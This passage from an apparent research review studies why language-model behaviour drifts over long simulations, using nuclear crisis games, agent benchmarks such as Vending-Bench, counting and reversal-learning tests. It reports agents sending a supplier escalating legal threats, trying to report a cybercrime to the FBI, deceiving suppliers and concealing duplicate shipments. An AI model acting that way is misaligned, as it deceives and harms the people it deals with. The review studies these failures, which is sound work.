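| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

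If deadlines had no effect on who won, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2's would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The figure for Claude is the same, but the two results are not independent because the models played six of the games against each other. Claude won the three without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won the three with one.

GPT-5.2's other games were against Gemini. It lost the only open-ended game and won three of the five with a deadline. It faced Claude, the stronger opponent overall, in three of its four open-ended games but only three of its eight deadline games. This difference alone could have raised its win rate in deadline games. According to one footnote, Claude won a deadline game against GPT-5.2, which contradicts Claude's reported 0–3 record in those games. If the footnote is right, GPT-5.2 won 63 per cent of its deadline games rather than 75 per cent.

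Win rates are also misleading about which model changed. Claude's mean action hardly changed, and the median of its highest action per game was about 850 with and without a deadline. Claude seems to have lost more often mainly because GPT-5.2 played differently. GPT-5.2's median highest action rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in deadline games. It reached 450 or more in all eight deadline games, but in only one of six open-ended appearances (counting both copies in the game it played against itself). A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so the evidence that GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour is much stronger than the evidence from wins.

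### The crises differed too

According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), GPT-5.2 escalated sharply when explicit deadlines "were introduced". But Payne used different crises for the games with deadlines. The open-ended games were about a test of an alliance or a rising power challenging a declining one. The deadline games were about a race for minerals (15 turns), fear of a first strike (15), the survival of a regime (20) and a military standoff (12). Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, but he thinks the deadlines are the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

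However, the deadline briefings also gave players more reason to use nuclear weapons. The first-strike briefing says that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The regime briefing warns that the leaders face imprisonment or execution, and that all options must be considered. The standoff briefing tells one side that it must rely on nuclear deterrence. In its written reasons, GPT-5.2 mentioned such stakes as well as the deadline. In the regime game, it wrote that "the existential framing and time pressure" could distort its judgement. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, quotes it calling a high risk "rational under existential stakes".

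The minerals race is the best evidence for an effect of the deadline, because its briefing doesn't mention nuclear weapons or national survival, though it does say that whoever controls less territory after turn 15 loses everything. GPT-5.2's highest actions in its two minerals games were 450 and 725, and it won both. Its highest actions in open-ended games ranged from 125 to 450. Two games are too few to be conclusive, and the stakes also differed from those in the open-ended games.

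Payne's paper quotes from a minerals game on turn 40 and a standoff game on turn 18, well past both deadlines, and reports that GPT-5.2 remained restrained in the first-strike crisis when the deadline was not enforced. If these games used the same briefings, they would help isolate the effect of the deadline, but the paper's list of open-ended games includes none of them. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* uses a cleaner design, in which models play the same Prisoner's Dilemma and the prompt states either a fixed number of rounds or a chance of continuing.

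### What a known last round should change

Game theorists work out the effect of a known ending by *backward induction*, reasoning from the last round back to the first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short proof for a game in which a donor can give up c points to help another player. In the last round, T, the donor scores −c for helping and 0 for refusing. Nobody can reward or punish the choice afterwards, so a donor who cares only about points refuses.

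In round T − 1, players know that everyone will refuse in round T, whatever happens now. Helping therefore cannot improve the donor's future, and the choice is again between −c and 0. The same argument applies to round T − 2 and every earlier round, so the donor refuses in every round. If nobody knows which round is the last, the argument cannot start, and helping can leave the donor better off, as cooperation could in the Memory Curse games.

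A model that behaves the same whether or not it knows when the game will end is not necessarily the better reasoner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that people usually cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games. It analysed 7,668 ten-round sequences from 25 models and found that some models still cooperated most of the time in round ten. Their written reasons mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. These models may value cooperation for its own sake, or they may not have used backward induction.

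A model can also respond to a known ending without reasoning backwards from it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had an uncertain ending than when it had a fixed length. The difference was 1.8 to 3.3 of the game's tokens, depending on the temperature setting. But backward induction would also require the model to respond to its position in the game, and it did not. The paper concludes that the model had retrieved a general association between the type of ending and the appropriate strategy. Smaller models made the same choices in both versions.

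A simple comparison of games with and without deadlines would miss this form of memorisation, because the recalled strategy changes in the right direction. To detect it, researchers could vary the number of rounds left while keeping the description of the ending the same.

### Did GPT-5.2 respond to the last turn?

A player who is behind on the last turn of Payne's game has a strong reason to escalate, because escalation can gain territory and the opponent has no later turn to retaliate. On turn 15 of a minerals game, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. If the aim is to win, this is a sensible response to the rules, so it is not temporal instability.

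In the regime game, GPT-5.2 reasoned back one more step. On turn 19 of 20, it wrote that this turn had to set the conditions for the last one. It chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes (value 725), which an accident turned into strategic nuclear war.

Last-turn reasoning does not explain all of GPT-5.2's escalation. Six of the twelve deadline games ended more than two turns before the deadline. In one first-strike game, the model chose a final nuclear warning, with a value of 950, on turn 5 of 15. The briefing's advice to strike first explains that choice better than a deadline ten turns away.

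The games that Payne calls open-ended also had a last turn, because the models knew that play would stop after turn 40. Two games lasted that long. In one, Claude was losing badly to GPT-5.2 until the last turn, when it signalled an action worth 175, chose one worth 850, and won. This was the same kind of gamble that GPT-5.2 made on the last turn of deadline games, and it gave Claude one of its three open-ended wins over GPT-5.2.

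In the other 40-turn game, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went above 125, although one was slightly behind at the end. GPT-5.2 had used a nuclear weapon when it was behind on the last turn of the minerals game, so its restraint in this game is a better candidate for temporal instability than its earlier escalation. It may have reacted to the word "deadline" and the warnings around it rather than to the number of turns left. However, this was a single game, and the alliance briefing did not say that a small deficit on turn 40 meant total defeat.

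Judging either choice also requires knowing what the player wants. Payne assumes that leaders seek security for their state, but notes that this goal is not explicit in the program. A leader who would rather lose territory than risk nuclear war is right to hold back. Payne suggests that training on human ratings of its answers gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, which only the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

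The opponents' forecasts are easier to fault. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points and took GPT-5.2's earlier unfulfilled threats as a sign of weakness. It considered that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behaviour, but still forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 chose a strategic nuclear threat and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in the regime game, forecasting a conventional attack just before the nuclear strikes. Both models gave too much weight to GPT-5.2's restraint in earlier turns, when it still had time to recover, just as the equal-weight learner gives too much weight to evidence from before the coin is swapped.

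Payne sees strong parallels between the models' styles here and in the 2025 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, but their responses to the time horizon were reversed. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Gemini adjusted sharply when matches became short and OpenAI's model did not. In the nuclear games, GPT-5.2 changed and Gemini's mean action stayed almost the same. Sensitivity to the horizon therefore does not seem to be a stable trait of one company's models across newer versions and different games.

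### Cold War patterns

Payne considers the objection that the models were matching patterns from the Cold War. He replies that the models behaved very differently from one another under the same briefings, and that each kept its style whichever state it led. They also used nuclear weapons often, which neither side did in the Cold War. This is good evidence that the models were not replaying historical events, even though the leaders' profiles closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev.

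It is weaker evidence against the idea that the models recalled their strategies. Payne notes that much Cold War writing treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and different models could draw on different parts of that literature. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never chose to do so. Payne thinks this limit came from Claude's own reasoning because no explicit rule in its training data sets it. However, the difference between threatening force and using it is central to the work of Thomas Schelling, the nuclear strategist whose ideas Payne finds throughout the games.

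Because such texts may influence models, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that nuclear strategists consider how models will absorb what they write. They also argue that these games provide evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and they conclude that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

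A counterfactual variant could help distinguish reasoning from recall. If the rules, stated clearly in the prompt, gave territory to the side that escalated less, a model that worked out its strategy should become more restrained as the deadline approached, while one that recalled a familiar story of last-minute brinkmanship would still escalate.

### A horizon the players never knew

Researchers can also misjudge a model by assuming it knew when the game would end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, had seven models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and exchange messages before each move. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that players knew the game could last no more than 15 rounds. Backward induction would then imply defecting in every round, so they described a sustained cooperation rate of 70 per cent as a departure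 from the rational prediction.

Their second version corrects this. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number, so the players did not know which round was last and could not reason backwards from it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the benchmark and now report the cooperation without comparing it to an equilibrium.

They also found that an apparent decline in cooperation was largely a software error. The recorded rate fell to 76 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for players anticipating the end. In 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, one model, Kimi K2, used its whole output limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. Among real answers from all the models, cooperation was 94.5 per cent in the first two rounds and 89.5 per cent in the last five. The second version retracts the first version's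 claim, which attributed "strategic defection timing" to Kimi K2.

### Six models and groups of students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with students in four crisis exercises at American universities. Three exercises had two rounds and covered the Middle East, the Arctic, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. The fourth had one round and covered a wildfire. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. They chose each action from three to six options, which instructors had rated for severity.

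The table gives the share of decisions in which a model chose exactly the same option as the students.

| Model | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Random picks from such menus would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, so agreement in round two was little or no better than chance. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models start with strategies they share with people, but update them differently from people as the situation becomes more complex.

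The experiment cannot support the second part of that conclusion. The students saw and discussed the results of round one before choosing again, but under the published prompt a model gives its choices for both rounds in a single answer. The model also chose for every country in the exercise. It therefore received no new events between rounds, so the comparison cannot show how such events would have changed its strategy.

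The two rounds also covered different sets of decisions. Round one had 63 decisions, but round two had only 45, because the wildfire exercise, which had 18 decisions and the highest agreement, had no second round. If ChatGPT matched the students on 14 of those 18, its agreement on the other exercises was the same in both rounds. The same would be true of Qwen if it matched them on 8. Gemini, Claude and Mistral would show a decline on the other exercises even if they had matched the students on all 18, though Gemini's would be only one decision.

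Chosen actions became more severe between rounds for the students and for all six models. For Mistral, the probability that a second-round action was more severe than a first-round action was 76 percentage points higher than the probability that it was less severe. This gap was smallest for Qwen, at 45 points. The students may have been reacting to what happened in round one, but the models could not have been.

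The models may have learned from their training text that crises usually get worse, and written a second round to match. This would be temporal instability if the task gave them no reason to escalate. But the second-round menus may have contained harsher options, and the loss of the wildfire exercise may have raised average severity. Giving a model the second-round menu first would show how much the menu matters.

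Two rounds provide only one change to measure, so they cannot show whether agreement would keep falling, level off or recover. Nor can they distinguish a steady accumulation of errors from a single shift between rounds. A longer exercise in which models received the results of each round could distinguish these patterns, especially with repeated runs to measure ordinary variation.

A model can also disagree with the students without being wrong. The instructors rated options for severity, not for correctness, and Solopova and colleagues state that agreement does not measure the quality of a decision. Exact matching also ignores how close two choices are. When the students playing the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese Communist Party members, Gemini cut semiconductor exports to China by 10 per cent and Grok cut them by 50 per cent, and both counted as disagreements. A second group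 of students playing the same roles would provide the missing baseline. If the two groups agreed on only half of their choices, Gemini's agreement of 0.54 in round one would be about as high as the agreement between humans.

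## Long tasks in which the model sees its own errors

In tasks much longer than the two-round crisis exercises, instability can have a simpler explanation than memorisation. A model may know the right rule throughout but occasionally fail to apply it. Over hundreds of steps, such failures are enough to ruin most runs.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. The chance of an error-free run falls to one half when

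n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model with 99 per cent accuracy at every step has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, the figure is about 693 steps, and with 99.99 per cent, about 6,931. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these three models, yet each can work about ten times as long as the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

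The same formula describes how small order effects led to unpredictable paths on web tasks. It assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues' experiments show that the error rate often does not stay constant.

### A running total of random numbers

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only execution. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a random whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model is therefore given both the plan, which is the sequence of words, and the knowledge, which is the dictionary. It cannot recall the answers from training, because a program draws new numbers for each dictionary.

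The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right in the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per turn would produce that result, but the model's first-turn accuracy was well above this. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step.

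The researchers also measured accuracy turn by turn. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on. The growing length of the text or the errors in it could have caused this.

To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, much as the Memory Curse experiments replaced rounds of a game. They varied the share of wrong totals in the invented history and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, which is the evidence for self-conditioning.

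A model that noticed the false totals and recalculated the true one would also count as wrong on this measure. This is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn without written working.

Greater scale solved only part of the problem. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, lost almost no accuracy in this way, but they still became less accurate when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

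### What written reasoning and a shorter history change

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not prevent self-conditioning, so the training seems to matter. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may weaken the tendency to continue the text. Sinha and colleagues also note that the software removes earlier reasoning from the prompt, so the model starts its reasoning anew at each turn.

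Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested separately what a model gains from reasoning now and from seeing its earlier reasoning. Their agents had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. From time to time, a message announced that a file's lock had changed but did not give its new state, so the agent had to work it out from the history. Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8 per cent of its attempts without reasoning, and in 1.4 to 2.3 per cent with it. The rate was about as low when its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt as when the software removed it. In this task, at least, the benefit did not depend on a fresh start. (In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning did help.)

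An agent can go wrong late in a run without having made an earlier mistake, because notes that were correct when it wrote them can become outdated and mislead it. In 75 cases, a note recorded that a file was unlocked, and a later event locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it could not. When it could see its notes and also reasoned again, it moved the file in 21 cases.

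Another remedy is to limit how many earlier turns the model sees. When Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, its context contained fewer of its own errors and it stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total because the last answer contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma models at first, but the checks filled up the context, and Qwen's reasoning models often made new mistakes while checking.

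Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. Among 2025 models required to be 80 per cent accurate, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of 99.99 per cent per step and Gemini's 99.8 per cent.

### Two curves with different shapes

Constant reliability and self-conditioning can produce the same share of error-free runs, because self-conditioning starts only after a model has made a mistake. They differ in the accuracy of individual steps after the first mistake. In the table, both models have a 1 per cent chance of error at each step until then. Afterwards, the constant model's error rate stays at 1 per cent, while the self-conditioning model's rises to 10 per cent.

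| Step | Runs still error-free, either model | Accuracy at this step, constant | Accuracy at this step, self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.0% | 93.3% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 99.0% | 90.4% |

If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, its errors are scattered over the run, and the share of runs with no errors after n steps is pⁿ. If seeing its own errors makes the model more likely to make others, errors cluster after the first one. If the length of the text also causes errors, the share of error-free runs falls faster than pⁿ, because the risk rises even in runs without a mistake.

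In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) concludes that models' reliability per step stays constant over long tasks. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine mostly older models on four kinds of task, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links with tool calls. Tasks had between 2 and 32 steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, constant reliability fitted the results better than either a linear decline or a sudden drop in success. But Mittal did not fit a curve in which the error rate rises gradually, and with at most five task lengths, such a curve would be hard to distinguish from a constant rate.

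Another of Mittal's results seems to contradict the constant rate. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Self-conditioning could explain the drop, but so could earlier mistakes carried forward. If an account balance is wrong at step 5, it will probably still be wrong at step 20, even if the model handles every step in between correctly. Sinha and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by scoring each update separately.

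Results on the hidden-chain task fit a constant error rate per step poorly. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of 2 or 4 steps and 87 per cent of those with 8. At a constant rate, it would have completed about 76 per cent of chains with 16 steps (0.87²), but it completed 13 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67 per cent at 8 steps to 27 per cent at 16, compared with the 45 per cent expected at a constant rate. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 15 runs per setting, but Qwen's shortfall is too large to be chance.

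In the other three tasks, self-conditioning does not seem to be the main cause of the decline. Mittal also presented all the steps in a single prompt, so the model could not see its own earlier answers. Success was lower overall but fell with task length at about the same rate. The log odds of success dropped by 0.40 for each doubling of length, compared with 0.44 when the steps came one per turn. If models had been failing mainly because they saw their own errors, hiding those errors should have slowed the decline.

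Shortening the history made the decline steeper, at 0.69 per doubling, whereas it had helped with the running total. The removed turns may have contained information the models still needed. A shorter history removes both old errors and useful facts, so its effect depends on the task.

Averaging over different tasks can also hide how success on each kind of task falls with length. Suppose a model has 99.9 per cent accuracy per step on half its tasks and 95 per cent on the rest. It completes 67 per cent of all tasks at 20 steps. If accuracy per step were the same on every task, that figure would imply 13 per cent at 100 steps, but the model completes 46 per cent, nearly all from the easier half. Similar averaging may explain Mittal's projections, which put success at 42 per cent for 8 steps and 24 per cent for 100, from an average reliability of 0.61. A single model with that reliability would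 complete 8 steps only 2 per cent of the time.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts. They tested ten open-weight models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8 per cent of short tasks. Treating long tasks as four times the length of short ones, they predicted that it would solve 33 per cent of long tasks (0.758⁴), but it solved 22.2 per cent. By the same rule, however, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted. Human working time is also a poor guide to the number of steps, since some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls.

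Execution is also only part of the difficulty in more realistic tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and forgotten constraints became the main causes of failure. The researchers lengthened tasks by adding sub-goals as well as steps, so the longer tasks also required more planning. Sinha and colleagues removed that requirement by supplying the plan, but most long simulations do not supply one.

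### Counting identical items

Counting requires even less knowledge than adding. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models sequences such as "a, a, a" and asked for the number of items. They tried every length in ascending order and defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it is right more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. From the oldest to the newest models, the median rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models can take in grew about 80-fold.

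Models counted almost perfectly up to a limit and then failed abruptly, which does not look like an accumulation of independent slips. If every item carried the same small risk of error, a model with a capacity of 50 would fall from 80 to 20 per cent accuracy between about 16 and 116 items. In the experiment, this fall typically spanned only a tenth of a model's capacity, which would be about five items for that model. Some wrong answers were off by exactly 100, and others were round numbers that looked like guesses.

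Across 77 models that can work with or without reasoning, turning it on produced a median change in capacity of zero, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. In a different task, tracking objects as they swapped places, reasoning improved 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6 across the group. According to Dai and Fan, this is because written notes help only when the model can tie each note to a recognisable place in the text. A running total has such places, because each turn has its own word and answer, but identical items have none.

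The test requires no recalled knowledge, so recall cannot explain these results, but a practised routine might partly explain them. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. A general counting rule should work equally well with both. The model may have had more practice with commas, which are far more common in lists, but one symbol may also be easier for it to process than the other.

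The first version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* concluded that models imitate rule-following with a limited set of internal states, like a person counting on their fingers. The current version makes the narrower claim that models lose count at a finite length, and treats the connection to other long tasks as a hypothesis. The main support for this hypothesis is a correlation between the length at which models lose count and the length of task they can complete, as estimated by the research organisation METR. The correlation was 0.74 after adjusting for general ability, but it covers only 24 models.

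### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has an agent run a small business for months by doing tasks that are individually easy. Each agent started with 500 dollars and a vending machine that cost 2 dollars a day to operate. The agent found suppliers, ordered goods by email, set prices and instructed a helper program to stock the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The model received the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history and could store notes elsewhere.

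Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run sold nothing. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Every model had runs that derailed, often after the same small misunderstanding. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have been enough, but the agent decided that something had gone seriously wrong.

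In one such run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, discovered that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. For about 1,300 messages, OpenAI's o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of using them. These loops resemble self-conditioning, since each message adds to a history of failure that the model then continues. Agents rarely recovered. One that did, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave up for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on a delivery email and resumed selling.

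Sales did not seem to stop because the context was full. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its context filled up, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. GPT-4o mini agents did worse when they could see more of their history. Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.17 across nine models between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped.

That correlation is weak evidence, because it depends on a single model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but would have taken 111 days to fill its context, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even the higher figure would not show that a full context causes failure, because a model that sends many messages per simulated day both fills its context and stops selling on earlier dates. The long gaps for individual models are better evidence.

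The 2025 scores are now largely out of date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to its original benchmark, simulates a full year and scores agents by their final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the added difficulties include adversarial suppliers and delays. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

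Early collapse no longer seems to affect the best models. GPT-6 Astra's average on the leaderboard has a margin of $1,074. Even if this is a standard error, which implies the widest spread between runs, none of its runs can have ended below about $10,000. Some of the remaining faults are quite consistent over time. All three models in the newer test deceived their suppliers, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

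In the newest successor, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents choose their own business ideas and compete for profit in the real world. In early figures, eight of the businesses had each made at most four sales and lost between 18 and 503 dollars. Poor business ideas could explain these losses as easily as incoherent management, so the losses are weak evidence about temporal instability.

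### Measuring when a run breaks

A final score does not show when a run went wrong. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can estimate this from many runs. The *hazard* at each step is the share of the remaining runs that fail at that step. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail at step 1 and 90 of the remaining 900 fail at step 2, the hazard is 10 per cent both times. Multiplying the chances of getting through each step gives the survival curve, which is at 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, after two steps.

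Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this method to 84,540 runs of a task modelled on psychology experiments on delayed rewards. At each of 20 steps, an agent could keep waiting or claim its reward, which ended the run. The researchers varied the agent's persona, its instructions for deliberating and whether other agents could see its choices, then estimated how each factor changed the hazard over time.

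A hazard can change for several reasons. It can fall because the least patient agents leave first, even if no individual agent becomes more patient. The method also cannot detect self-conditioning, which would appear only after the first claim, because that claim ends the run. Whether claiming early is a mistake depends on how much the agent gains by waiting.

Among the agents' 13,780 written reasons for claiming the reward, early ones were more often impulsive, while later ones more often mentioned fatigue or weighed pros and cons. A model cannot get tired between steps, so the mentions of fatigue are probably stylistic memorisation of human writing about waiting. Longer reasons were also more likely to contain contradictions.

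Khanal and colleagues look for the breaking point within a single run, using the variety of tools an agent calls. Over a window of five calls, they calculate the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. Entropy is zero if all five calls use the same tool and 2.32 bits if each uses a different one. The researchers record a "meltdown" when entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Three different tools in five calls give at most 1.52 bits and four give 1.92, so in practice the threshold means at least four different tools.

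This measure would miss the typical loops in Vending-Bench. An agent that alternates between sending an angry email and waiting for the next day uses only two tools, so its entropy never exceeds 1 bit. O3-mini's 1,300 messages contained no tool calls. The measure can also mistake productive work for a breakdown, since an agent may have good reason to search, read, write and run a program in quick succession. On the longest tasks, Khanal and colleagues found the highest meltdown rates in DeepSeek V3 (19 per cent) and MiniMax M2.5 (13 per cent), which also completed the most of those tasks. They suggest that capable models try ambitious strategies that sometimes end in repeated calls to the same tool. But such repetition would lower the entropy, so the high rates may just reflect more varied work.

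For a vending business, the day of the last sale is a simpler marker, and a survival curve could combine it across runs. Finding the cause would still require reading earlier parts of the run, because the mistaken belief about a delivery comes before sales stop.

### Length effects and the memorisation claim

Models became less accurate during the running-total task and lost count of identical items, although they could not have memorised the answers to either task. A decline in accuracy over a long simulation is therefore not by itself evidence of memorisation. Better evidence would be lower accuracy on an unfamiliar task than on an equally difficult familiar one at the first step, before errors can accumulate.

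Comparing only final results can exaggerate such a difference. Suppose a model follows the rules of a familiar game correctly in 99 per cent of rounds and those of an altered version in 97 per cent. After 50 rounds, this difference of two percentage points leaves 61 per cent of its runs free of errors in the familiar game and 22 per cent in the altered one. A researcher who saw only the final figures might conclude that the model had memorised the familiar game and could not apply the new rules, although it applied them correctly in almost every round.

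Self-conditioning is a kind of pattern-matching, but the pattern is in the context rather than the training data. If correcting the errors in the history lets a model play the altered game as well as it did at the start, those errors caused the decline. If the model still gives the answer that fits the original game, memorisation becomes a more likely explanation.

Both causes may have contributed to the vending agents' failures. The failures began with a wrong belief about a delivery, and the agents' responses then resembled familiar kinds of writing, such as legal threats and crime reports. Delivering the goods before the agent's first action of the day would remove the original mistake. If the threats and reports also disappeared, the familiar style would have been a consequence of the failure, not its cause.

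## Learning a hidden rule, and relearning it when it changes

Even an agent whose choices never drift will fail if it keeps following the old rule after the rule for its task changes. Psychologists test for this with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which one counts. They are told only whether each match was right, and after a run of correct answers the rule changes without warning. *Perseveration* means sticking to the old rule after feedback has shown that it no longer works. People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a rule that still works, so *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) scores language models on both mistakes.

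Two studies from 2025 found mostly perseverative errors, which come from continuing to follow the old rule after it has changed. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, people made more random errors than perseverative ones, while every language model except DeepSeek's made more perseverative errors. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* reports that models' perseverative errors did not become rarer as they saw more of the new rule, even though the models were told that the rule would change.

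### Two planets and a hidden state

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reduced the problem to a choice between two options. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each played a space explorer who visits planet E or planet V on each of 250 trials and gains or loses 100 gold coins. In one hidden state, E wins 80 per cent of the time and V 20 per cent. In another, these chances are reversed. In a tie state, each planet wins half the time.

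The state changes once the player has chosen the better planet in seven of the last ten trials, or after 16 trials if that hasn't happened. In the tie state, the planet that was worse before counts as the better one. In the fixed schedule, the states cycle from E being better, to neither, to V, and back to E. In the random schedule, the next state is equally likely to be either of the other two. The prompt listed all past choices and outcomes, stated that the better planet might change several times, and allowed only a one-letter answer. Each model played 200 runs of each schedule.

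*Win-stay* is the share of wins after which a player repeats its choice, and *lose-shift* is the share of losses after which it changes. Perseveration here is the number of trials in a row that the player keeps choosing the planet that used to be better after a change of state. All three models had win-stay rates above 93 per cent.

| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration (trials) | Wins in 250 trials |
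|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | – | 0.495 | 2.9 | 137 |

The human figures come from an online experiment with the same states and switching rule, which Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*. They excluded participants who chose the better option less than 55 per cent of the time. If the table uses the same sample, its human figures leave out the people who performed worst.

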